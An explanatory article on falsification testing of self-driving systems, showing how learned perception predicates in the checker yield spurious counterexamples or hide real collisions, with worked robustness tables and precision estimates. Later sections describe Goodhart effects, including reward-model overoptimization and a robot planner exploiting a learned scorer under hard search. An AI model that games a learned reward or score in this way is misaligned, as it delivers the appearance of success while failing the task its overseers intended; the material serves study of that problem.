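# Spurious counterexamples in falsification with learned perception predicates

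## How falsifiers search for violations, and where learned models enter

Falsification is a way of testing machines that act in the physical world. A program called a falsifier runs a simulated car, aircraft or robot through one scenario after another, searching for a run in which the machine breaks a requirement, such as keeping clear of pedestrians. It reports any such run as a counterexample, which engineers use to find and repair the fault. Falsification is most dependable when the requirement concerns quantities that the simulator stores exactly. When a neural network supplies one of those quantities, the falsifier may report a spurious counterexample, a run in which the network erred and nothing dangerous happened. The opposite error is a missed hazard, a dangerous run that the test passes or never reaches.

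### The system and its simulation

A cyber-physical system combines software and physical machinery that interact over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. In a self-driving car, the system under test is the driving software, which usually has four stages. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects with types and positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will be a few seconds later, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

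The stages form a loop with the environment. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposed dividing the search between the learned component and the rest of the system, and used an automatic emergency brake as its example. A camera and an image classifier detect an obstacle, a controller sets the brakes according to the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, and the braking changes the distance and therefore the next image. A closed-loop simulation reproduces this cycle. At each time step, the simulator computes the next state from the current state and inputs, then generates sensor data from the new state. The sequence of states and inputs is the trace of the run.

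Closing the loop matters because the same perception error can be harmless or fatal. Missing an obstacle for a single frame at 60 meters may not affect the car, but missing it for a full second at 10 meters may cause a collision.

The falsifier varies a few scenario parameters and builds each image from them. In one example, Dreossi and colleagues vary the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance and the brightness of the scene, which gives a search space of three dimensions. Searching pixel by pixel over color images of 1000 by 600 pixels would mean choosing 1.8 million color values with 256 settings each, and nearly all the combinations are noise. Other tests might vary the initial speed of the car or the moment at which a pedestrian steps off the curb.

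If x is the scenario parameters and f(x) is the trace that the simulator produces from them, falsification is the search for an x for which f(x) violates the requirement. The falsifier can treat the system under test as a black box, running and observing it without any knowledge of its internals. Corso and colleagues distinguish this task from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A plain falsifier ignores likelihood, so its counterexample may describe a situation that hardly ever arises.

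*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out that whether a cyber-physical system satisfies its specification is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Falsifiers therefore search for violations instead of trying to prove that none exist. A proof would be preferable because, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a falsifier's failure to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists.

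### From a requirement to a number

A falsifier can only check a requirement that is stated precisely, so falsifiers commonly take requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For example, the requirement that the distance to the obstacle is always above zero is written G[0,T] (d(t) > 0), where G (for "globally") means always, d(t) is the distance at time t and T is the length of the run.

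The checker is the program that evaluates the formula on a trace. If it returned only true or false, the falsifier would have little information to guide its search, since a near miss and a comfortable stop would get the same result. Signal temporal logic therefore also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how far a run is from violating the formula and is negative if the run violates it. To compute robustness, the checker first turns each elementary condition into a margin. The margin for "distance above zero" is the distance itself, and the margin for "speed at most 14 meters per second" is 14 minus the speed.

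Consider two invented runs in which a car brakes for an obstacle:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 30 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Run A, speed (m/s) | 13 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 30 | 18 | 8.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

"Always" takes the minimum over time. For the distance formula, run A has robustness 2.5 and satisfies it, while run B has robustness −0.5 and is a counterexample. "And" takes the smaller of two values. Suppose the formula also requires that the speed never exceed 14. Run A's speed margins are 1, 3, 7, 11 and 14. Their minimum is 1, which is smaller than 2.5, so the combined robustness is 1. "Not" changes the sign, so run A has robustness −2.5 for the formula "the distance does not always stay above zero". "Eventually" means "not always not", so its two sign changes turn the minimum into a maximum.

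The distance in the table is a signed gap, which is negative when the outlines of the car and obstacle overlap. An ordinary distance is never negative, so a collision could not score below zero. Requiring a safety margin also solves this problem. Dreossi and colleagues write their requirement as "always, distance at least τ", where τ is a threshold such as 5 meters.

The combined score compared 2.5 meters with 1 meter per second because the minimum ignores units. A signal with large numerical values, such as engine revolutions, can therefore mask the others or be masked by them.

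Whether a run violates the formula also depends on the formula's time window. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The falsifier chooses seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car passes 120 just after the window closes, so the run satisfies the formula with a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of −0.21, which makes that run a counterexample.

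### Searching for low robustness

With robustness as the score, falsification becomes minimization. The falsifier runs a scenario, computes its robustness, and uses the result to propose the next scenario, stopping when the robustness falls below zero. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes this as hill climbing in the direction of decreasing robustness. Nested min and max operations put kinks in the score, and a search that only moves toward lower robustness can get stuck in a local minimum well above zero.

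Random sampling avoids that problem because it draws each scenario without regard to earlier results and uses the score only to detect violations, which make it negative. When violations are rare, finding one can take impractically long.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the robustness values observed so far. For each untried scenario, the model gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty. The falsifier simulates the scenario that looks most promising, for instance the one with the largest expected improvement, and updates the model with the result. The extra computation is worthwhile when simulations are slow, but Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many samples.

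Evolutionary search maintains a population of scenarios. The falsifier is most likely to select those with low robustness as parents. It then combines the parameters of two parents (crossover) and changes some at random (mutation) to produce the next generation. Corso and colleagues observe that such algorithms are not guaranteed to converge but can work well on very large input spaces.

How much the guidance helps depends on the requirement, and it helps little where violations are common. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between falsifiers, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. On the 120 speed limit just described, random sampling failed in all ten trials. ForeSee, which combines hill climbing with a tree search over the parts of the formula, succeeded in eight. CRLFal,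 which uses reinforcement learning, succeeded in all ten after about 31 simulations on average, although it searched a more restricted family of inputs. A Bayesian optimizer failed in all ten, but it had to spread its 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for that car model. On another requirement, that engine speed stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds, random sampling needed fewer than eight simulations on average and the Bayesian optimizer needed about ten.

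Language models have lately joined the list of search engines. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues prompt one with the names of the inputs and outputs, the scores of earlier runs and the output values at the critical moment of each. It needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 specifications, and on six it typically found a violation at the first attempt. (A name like "throttle" is a fair hint about how to make a car go too fast.)

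Each guided method minimizes the score it receives and cannot distinguish a low score caused by danger from one caused by a scoring error.

### Ground truth and classifier errors

A simulator generates its images from an internal record of each object's position, speed and type. This record is the ground truth, and a checker that reads it is a true-state checker. Real roads have no such record, so testers there have to label recordings by hand or use better instruments than the car's own. A simulator's ground truth is exact for the simulated world, but it doesn't show whether a physical car would behave the same way.

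A neural network may be part of the system under test, like the image classifier in the emergency brake. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) built a framework that tests automated driving systems with such components against requirements in signal temporal logic. If a true-state checker finds a collision in such a test, the simulated car did collide, however well the network performed. A network may also be part of the checker. A learned predicate is a condition in the specification whose truth or score comes from a trained model, for example "no pedestrian is in the car's path" as judged from the camera image. Testers resort to learned predicates when they have no exact record of what happened, or when the simulator doesn't store the property they care about, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

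A yes-or-no classifier can err in two ways. A false positive is a yes where the truth is no, and a false negative is a no where the truth is yes. The error rate is the total number of both errors divided by the number of test images. A pedestrian detector with nine false positives and one false negative in 1,000 images therefore has the same 1 percent error rate as one with one false positive and nine false negatives, but the second would be more dangerous in a car because it misses pedestrians more often.

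In the car's perception, a false positive can cause needless braking and a false negative can cause a crash. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) found a simulated scene in which the network missed traffic cones because the car behind them was orange, and the test vehicle changed lanes too late and hit that car. In the checker, a false positive can turn a safe run into a reported violation, and a false negative can hide a real one. The checker is especially sensitive to false positives under the "always" operator, which takes the minimum over time, so an error in one frame can push the score of a whole run below zero. To hide a collision, the network has to overestimate the distance in every frame in which the true distance is zero or less.

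Suppose the checker uses a camera and a network to measure the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and records 50 meters if the network detects nobody. In the first run, the street is empty except for a human figure painted on the asphalt to warn drivers. The car drives over the paint at a steady 10 meters per second, and the checker's network mistakes the figure for a pedestrian. In the second run, at night, a pedestrian in dark clothes stands in the lane. The car fails to brake, and the checker's network detects nobody.

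| Distance to nearest pedestrian (m) | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted figure, ground truth | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +50 |
| Painted figure, network | 39 | 29 | 19 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Dark clothes, ground truth | 39 | 29 | 19 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Dark clothes, network | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +50 |

The checker reports the painted figure as a violation and passes the collision with the best possible score. These errors also misdirect the search, because a guided falsifier uses the same scores to choose its next scenario. It will try more streets with painted figures and fewer scenarios with dark clothes at night. In this example, the checker has its own network. If it shared one with the car, a single false negative could both cause the collision and hide it.

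The word "spurious" comes from model checking, which exhaustively examines a simplified model of a design. The simplified model allows more behaviors than the design itself, so it can produce counterexamples that the real design cannot. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) calls these counterexamples spurious. It gives the example of a traffic light whose simplified model merges green and yellow into "go" and can therefore stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot do.

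Some falsifiers use "spurious" in nearly that sense. ARIsTEO, another tool in the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, searches a fast approximation of a slow simulation and treats a failure as spurious if it does not recur in the original simulation. Learned predicates require a broader definition, under which a counterexample is spurious if no real hazard occurred in the run, whether the false report came from a network, a defect in the simulator or a scenario that should not have been in the search.

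## Choosing what the search measures: true state, perceived state or a learned score

The checker gave the wrong result for the painted figure and the pedestrian in dark clothes because it evaluated both runs using a network's output. Before starting a search, a tester decides where to use learned models, and that decision largely determines which errors the search can make. "Violation" means something different in each of the four common arrangements.

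| Arrangement | What a violation means | Sources of spurious counterexamples | Sources of missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-state checker, network only in the car | The simulated car broke the requirement | Defects in the simulator, the replayed log or the checker's code | Scenarios the search never reached, dangers the requirement leaves out |
| Learned checker with its own network | The run broke the requirement according to the network | All of the above, plus false detections and measurement errors | All of the above, plus objects the checker's network missed |
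| One network shared by car and checker | The car broke the requirement in the world as it perceived it | As for a learned checker, but the car brakes for most false detections | Every collision with an object the shared network missed |
| Surrogate in place of the simulation | A fast model predicts that the simulated car would break the requirement | Wrong predictions of danger | Wrong predictions of safety |

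A surrogate replaces the simulation and not the checker, so testers can combine it with any of the other three.

### A true-state checker

In Dreossi and colleagues' emergency braking system, only the car uses the neural network classifier. The requirement refers to the simulator's own distance, so the classifier can fail on any number of images without producing a counterexample. When their analysis finds a misclassified image, the falsifier still has to check whether the error makes the whole system violate its requirement.

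*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) illustrates the distinction with two traffic scenes in which the car's perception misses another vehicle. In the first, the planned path probably leads into that vehicle, and in the second, the paths never meet. A true-state checker reports a collision only in the first scene, so a harmless misclassification cannot become a counterexample.

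Even when the search measures the true state, the simulation can produce spurious counterexamples. *AETHER* (2026) tested four planners in log replay, where the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Between 39 and 47 percent of the episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed vehicle drove into a tested car that had left its recorded path. The true-state checker recorded all of these collisions correctly, but when the surrounding vehicles could react, collisions of this kind fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes.

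The "true state" may also contain errors. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, whose recorded scenes come from an offline perception system run on the recordings afterwards. A checker that reads those scenes therefore uses a network's output, although a better one than the car had at the time. A true-state checker can also have bugs. *MANGO* (2026) generated checkers for simulated robot tasks and found that two of the simulator's functions were inaccurate. One tested whether the robot had lifted an object by comparing the object's height with a threshold measured from the ground. With both functions corrected, the checkers identified the step at which a run first went wrong in 78 percent of 336 failed runs.

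### A checker that reads a network

Even when the simulator stores everything the requirement mentions, a team may choose a learned checker, usually because it wants to use the same checker on the road. There, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes, a perception monitor has no ground truth to compare with.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present a monitor of this type, *PerceMon*, and connect it to the driving simulator CARLA. PerceMon evaluates temporal-logic requirements on the output of object detectors and trackers. A requirement might be that a detected pedestrian must not vanish from one frame to the next. A violation shows that the detector's output flickered, which may or may not have endangered anyone.

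*Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, gives some idea of how much worse a rule checker performs when it relies on a perception network. Their monitor checks driving rules such as "if the light is red or yellow, stop", and adjusts the car's acceleration when the car is about to break one. They tested two versions on three driving systems in the CARLA simulator. One version took its description of the scene from the simulator, and the other built it from camera images with a perception network called UniAD. Each system drove ten routes five times.

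On the driving system Interfuser, red-light infractions averaged 0.42 without the monitor, 0.04 when the monitor used the simulator's description, and 0.42 when it used the network's. Both versions of the monitor applied the same rule, but the one using the network's description brought no net reduction in red-light infractions. Toledo and colleagues suspect that UniAD missed distant traffic lights when used with another system, Pylot. They also warn that a false detection could trigger a needless correction.

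The comparison is not a pure measure of checking errors, because each version influenced its own runs. On a third system, TCP, collisions with vehicles averaged 0.10 without the monitor, 0.04 with the simulator's description and 0.22 with the network's. Toledo and colleagues put the increase down to their choice of rules, which covered only stop signs for that system. But the version with the simulator's description enforced the same rules and had fewer collisions, so perception errors are at least a plausible part of the explanation. (With 50 runs per version and a wide spread, chance is another.)

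### One network for the car and the checker

Sharing a network is convenient because the car already produces a list of objects that the checker can read. Some safety designs do this on real cars. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for calculating, among other things, how much distance a car must keep from others. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that systems built on these rules use the car's full perception to locate other cars and pedestrians. Similarly, according to Toledo and colleagues, users of REDriver, a tool that corrects a car's behavior while it drives, have to write their rules in terms of what the car's perception already outputs.

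Suppose the shared network fails to detect the pedestrian in dark clothes. The planner does not brake for the pedestrian, and the checker cannot measure the distance to them. The car hits the pedestrian, and the run again scores +50. *Safe Perception* (2022) makes the same point about safety mechanisms on the road, that an undetected object can lead to dangerous driving even when the decision-making has its own safety concept.

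Suppose the car's network misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 scenarios with a pedestrian in the lane, and the car hits all 20. If the same network is used to check for collisions, it would hide all of them. A separate checking network that misses one pedestrian in 20, independently of the car's network, would hide about one. Separate networks are rarely independent, because pedestrians in dark clothes at night are hard for any camera to see, so a realistic figure is somewhere between one and 20.

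Smaller perception errors can mislead the planner and the checker in the same way. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) estimates that a position error of about one meter, half the width of a lane, is enough to assign a vehicle to the wrong lane, and notes that a wrong speed leads to wrong assumptions about the required safety distance. If the planner and the checker both wrongly place an oncoming car in the next lane, the planner steers toward the car and the checker accepts the plan.

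If the shared network mistakes the painted figure for a pedestrian, the car brakes, the perceived distance stays above zero and the checker passes the run. Only a phantom that appears too close for the car to stop produces a spurious collision. A shared network therefore yields an unusually low share of false reports, and most of its reports show a planner mishandling objects that it had on its list. A tester who judged checkers by their share of false reports might well prefer this one, although it is the most dangerous of the four arrangements because it hides the failures that a test of learned perception should find.

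*Certified Control* argues that a conventional monitor on a real car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent every avoidable collision and tolerant enough not to intervene unnecessarily, because the last two together require sophisticated perception. In simulation, this conflict does not arise for any property the simulator stores. A team testing its on-road checker there can still record the true state and compare it with the checker's output.

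### Scoring every run twice

Comparing the verdicts on perceived and true state needs no new simulation if the recordings contain both the simulator's true state and the network's outputs (or the images needed to recompute them). The tester evaluates the same formula twice on each run, once with the perceived values and once with the true ones. Both evaluations have to use the same threshold and time window, or the verdicts may differ for reasons unrelated to perception.

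In run A from the previous section, the car brakes and stops 2.5 meters from the obstacle. Suppose the requirement is that the distance is always at least 2 meters, and the checker's network consistently underestimates the distance by a little.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (m) | 30 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Perceived distance (m) | 29.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

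The learned checker reports a violation and the true-state checker does not, so the counterexample is spurious. The largest error in the row is 0.9 meters, and the two scores also differ by 0.9. For a formula of this form, the scores cannot differ by more than the largest error, because changing every value by at most 0.9 cannot change the minimum by more than 0.9. If the network's errors never exceeded 0.9 meters, only runs with a learned score between −0.9 and +0.9 could have the wrong verdict. Missed and phantom objects exceed that error limit because they produce errors of tens of meters.

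Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, sorted a set of runs in this way. A simulated car follows another by camera, and a dark box at the roadside can mislead its vision. The true-state requirement is that the cars stay 5 to 15 meters apart. The learned checker uses only what the car can observe. It adds up the robustness of ten temporal-logic formulas, found by an automatic search, to reach a verdict. One formula requires the number of black pixels in the image to stay below 38 from some point after step 321, which roughly means that the car must not get too close to a black object.

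They stored each run's true states and observations as a pair and tested the checker on 400 runs. The cells below give their averages for the 69 unsafe runs. The counts for the safe runs follow from their reported precision (the share of alarms that were justified) of 0.95.

| | True-state checker: violated | True-state checker: satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Learned checker: violated | Both: 53 | Learned only: about 3 |
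| Learned checker: satisfied | True only: 16 | Neither: about 328 |

"Learned only" contains the spurious counterexamples caused by the checker, such as the painted figure. "True only" contains the hazards the checker missed, such as the pedestrian in dark clothes, and it stays empty if the tester rescores only the reported violations. Some of the 16 misses occurred because the checker, which is meant to give early warning, had to classify each run without its last 100 steps.

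Most of this does not show up in overall accuracy. Two of the rival methods tested by Nesterini and colleagues classified every run as safe. They missed all 69 unsafe runs but still had an accuracy of 0.83, because 331 of the 400 runs were safe.

A run in the "both" cell may still be spurious, for instance if a replayed car caused the collision. The counts also cover only the runs the falsifier chose. If the learned score guided the search, the "learned only" cell tends to collect many runs and the "true only" cell very few, even if the network would miss many hazards elsewhere.

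Double scoring is impossible for properties that can't be determined from the data the simulator stores, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross or whether a speed was sensible in snow. These properties need a learned predicate, which has its own uncertainty, and people have to provide the second verdict.

*AutoMT* (2025) did this for a tool that alters a driving scene, for example by adding snow, and reports a violation if the driving system doesn't respond as a rule requires. The tool and the human judges agreed on 66.2 percent of cases. In 14.8 percent only the tool reported a violation, and in 19 percent only the people did. Measured against the human judgments, about a third of the tool's reports were false, and it missed about 39 percent of the violations people saw. But human judgment is not ground truth in the way a simulator's state is. In one disputed case the car failed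 to slow down for snow and the judges saw nothing wrong, which *AutoMT* attributes to differing driving habits.

### Searching a fast surrogate

When each simulation is slow, a falsifier can search an approximation instead, as ARIsTEO does. If the approximation is a learned model, its errors produce spurious counterexamples even with a perfect checker. These are the easiest to eliminate, because running the original simulation shows whether each one is real.

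*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents a tool called FLEXIFAL. The tool runs the original model many times with random inputs and trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the starting state, the input signal and the time. It then searches for an input that the network predicts will lead to an unsafe state, using either adversarial attacks (algorithms that look for small input changes that alter a network's output) or tools for verifying networks. It simulates that input on the original model. If the simulated system enters the unsafe region, the counterexample is real and the search ends. Otherwise FLEXIFAL marks the counterexample as spurious, removes that input from the search space and searches again, for up to an hour.

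The network led to real counterexamples on 14 of 37 benchmark problems. Thirteen of the others were out of scope because this version handles only requirements of the form "never enter this region". On seven of the 14, the successful runs with the best adversarial attack didn't need to repeat the search. The worst case was an oscillator, where a verification tool had to repeat the search up to nine times and succeeded in six of ten runs.

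The extra simulations can take a negligible share of the time or nearly all of it. On one problem with two water tanks, the attack took 997 seconds and the check on the original model took a quarter of a second. On the car model with the 120 speed limit, the attack took 0.1 seconds and the checks took 72.44 seconds. Only one run in ten succeeded on that problem. These times exclude training the networks, which took up to 4.3 hours.

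Removing a spurious input excludes only that point, so the next search may return an almost identical one. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) instead corrects the surrogate by adding the real trace from the failed attempt to the training data and retraining the model from scratch. On three requirements for a magnet that a neural network keeps levitating, the method needed an average of 3.0, 2.4 and 4.8 runs of the real system. With a budget of ten runs per trial, it found a counterexample in all ten trials for each of the first two requirements, but in only six for the third.

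Re-simulation removes only the surrogate's errors. If a learned checker evaluates the original simulation, the painted figure will pass re-simulation as easily as it passed the first test. Re-simulation also does not recover hazards that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe, because the loop never simulates them. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines a low-compute driving simulator with a more faithful one, treats such false passes as more serious than false alarms, because they miss genuine failures rather than waste effort. It therefore uses the more faithful simulator wherever the two simulators are likely to disagree.

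A second method in FLEXIFAL offers some protection by simulating even where its surrogate predicts no violation. It predicts robustness with a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions through a series of yes-or-no questions. If no region has a negative prediction, the method picks the region whose prediction is closest to zero and runs random inputs from it on the original model. If it still has too few counterexamples, it retrains the tree on the results. Kundu and colleagues found counterexamples for 33 of the 37 problems this way. On a model of an F-16's ground-avoidance system, the method found its first counterexample after 400 simulations and had 50 counterexamples after 100 more.

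## Estimating how many reported violations will be false

Scoring every run twice shows which reports were false, but only after the search. A team that is still planning its search, or whose requirement has no true-state version, has to estimate the precision of its reports, meaning the share that are real hazards. Precision depends on how common hazards are and how often the checker errs. A guided search also changes precision because it favors runs with low scores.

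### Random sampling

Suppose that a falsifier draws scenarios at random and that hazards occur in 0.1 percent of runs. The checker detects 95 percent of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the safe runs. With these constructed figures, 100,000 runs divide as follows:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

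Precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 8.7 percent. In general, if h is the share of hazards, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, precision is dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

With hazards this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 9.1 percent, while cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. The checker would still report about 1,000 runs if the system had no hazards, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is.

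Running more simulations doesn't make a reported violation more likely to be real either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes how an imperfect verifier selects among many generated candidates. It factors the chance of ending with a correct candidate into the chance that the verifier accepts any candidate and the chance that an accepted candidate is correct. For a falsifier that samples at random and stops at its first report, a larger simulation budget increases only the first factor. The report arrives after about 91 runs on average and has an 8.7 percent chance of being real, whatever the budget.

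A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is plausible for a good model. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of what will happen next on the road. None generated a collision more than 1 percent of the time on routine clips from the nuScenes driving dataset. But a published rate may apply to single frames, whereas falsification requires the rate for whole runs. If a checker errs in 0.1 percent of frames and one bad frame is enough for a report, a run of 200 frames has an 18 percent chance of a false alarm, assuming errors are independent. Errors in neighboring frames usually occur together, which lowers the figure.

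Small tests leave the false-alarm rate very uncertain. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behavior, describes Provael, a tool that attacks robot policies and uses a fixed predicate to decide whether each attack succeeded. The predicate also reported success in two of 50 runs without any attack. That is a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 14 percent. Across that range, precision in the example above would fall from 8 to 0.7 percent.

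A precision figure from one test set also doesn't apply to another with fewer hazards. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built fast surrogates of two driving planners and compared the surrogates' predicted collisions with the planners' own on 5,119 recorded samples. For the planner SparseDrive, their percentages correspond to 82 collisions. The surrogate predicted 47 of these, and it also predicted 31 collisions that did not occur. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Qwen, as a hazard monitor on 15,321 driving frames, about one in six of them unsafe. The precision figures below are calculated from the reported rates.

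| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hazards in test data | Precision on test data | Precision with 0.1% hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive surrogate | 57% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 60% | 8.5% |
| Qwen as monitor | 4.6% | 0.3% | 16% | 75% | 1.5% |

Qwen has the higher precision on its own test data mainly because hazards were ten times as common there.

The share of hazards has to come from the current version of the system. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training logs to test agents that had learned by trial and error. In the log of a parking agent, 2.6 percent of episodes had failed. When they reran 4,547 of the configurations with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, leaving a failure rate of 1.4 percent.

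### Selecting the lowest scores

The calculation so far treats all reports alike, but a guided falsifier searches for the lowest score. Whether a very low score is better evidence of a hazard than a slightly negative one depends on the predicate's errors.

The measured margin is m = r + e, where r is the true margin and e is the predicate's error. The checker reports a run if m is below zero, and the run is a hazard if r is below zero. In both constructed examples below, r has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 5 meters and a standard deviation of 2 meters, so 0.6 percent of runs are hazards. The examples assume that the error is independent of the true margin and the falsifier draws runs at random, then selects by score.

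In the first example, the error is also Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Because r and e vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any departure from the mean score of 5:

expected r = 5 + (4 / (4 + 4)) × (m − 5)

A score of −1 is 6 meters below the mean, so the expected true margin is 5 − 3 = +2 meters. The true margin varies around that value with a variance of 4 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41 meters. Zero is 1.41 standard deviations below the expected value, so the chance of a real hazard is about 8 percent. At a score of −5, the expected true margin is zero and the chance is 50 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for language models trained against a learned reward. A lower score is better evidence of a real hazard here, but it exaggerates the danger because the expected true margin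 falls by only half a meter for every meter the search lowers the score.

In the second example, the predicate is exact in 99 percent of runs and has an error of −10 meters in the remaining 1 percent, perhaps because it detects a phantom object. Real hazards produce scores below zero in 0.62 percent of all runs, and errors on safe runs do so in 0.99 percent, so about 39 percent of the reports are real. The share is much smaller for scores below −3. When the predicate is exact, the score is below −3 only if the true margin is too, which happens in 0.003 percent of runs, but when it has the error, the true margin only has to be below 7, as it is in 84 percent of runs. As a result, only about 1 percent of the runs with scores below −3 are real hazards.

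| Measured margin (m) | Real hazards, Gaussian errors | Real hazards, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly −1 | 8% | 89% |
| Exactly −3 | 24% | 5% |
| Exactly −5 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| All runs below 0 | 10% | 39% |
| All runs below −3 | 34% | 1% |

When the predicate's errors are rare but large, a stronger search returns worse evidence until scores fall below −10. An error of that size cannot produce such scores without a real hazard. Yet this predicate looks better in an ordinary test, with a root-mean-square error of 1 meter compared with 2 meters for the Gaussian one. Object detectors are probably closer to the predicate with rare large errors, since they can miss objects or detect ones that aren't there.

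El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this contrast mathematically. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They proved that with Gaussian errors, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the best-scoring candidates fades extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative. They estimate that with thick-tailed errors, safely selecting the top 1 percent of candidates requires an overall correlation of 0.99995. A falsifier that keeps one run in a thousand is ten times as selective. These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the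 effect when both distributions have thin tails. They also constructed a case with thick-tailed errors in which optimizing too hard does harm.

### Searching beyond the test set

Both examples assume a fixed distribution of scenarios, but an optimizer changes it. Suppose figures painted on the road appear in one random scene in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 scenes will probably contain none, so the measured false-alarm rate will not reflect them. Once an evolutionary search finds one such scene and generates new scenes from it, much of the population may soon contain painted figures.

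*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their own environment, distinguishes regressional Goodhart, where a search selects for noise, from extremal Goodhart, where it reaches conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because a weak search may show no sign of it.

A guided search can also improve precision. If it reaches regions where real hazards are common, the base rate rises, and a larger share of reports will be real at the same error rates. Whether guidance raises or lowers precision overall has to be measured.

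The most direct measurements come from robotics, where planners and training algorithms search for behavior that a learned model scores highly. A falsifier also selects on a learned score, but searches for low safety scores. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained scorers on comparisons between pairs of short robot runs. At each step, a planner generated 256 candidate action sequences and favored those with high scores, with a temperature setting controlling how strongly. They ran most of the planning in an exact simulator, so that any loss relative to a perfect scorer came from the learned one.

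In one simulated task, a robot had to open a drawer. A scorer trained on human comparisons of 300 pairs agreed with 97 percent of the held-out comparisons. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none with hard search. A planner that used the true reward opened it every time under hard search and performed better than its starting policy.

Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person had marked as too close to call. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs when they ordered all the pairs by true reward, but never when they kept only the clear pairs. The scorer's high accuracy on clear cases had hidden its inability to rank close ones, which the planner needed it to do.

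Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 computer-labeled pairs, had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own candidates. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labeled data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. Ordinary test results therefore overstated how well the first scorer would do on the planner's candidates and understated how well the second would. Search helped on a window-opening task however many labels the scorer had, so a learned score does not always degrade under search.

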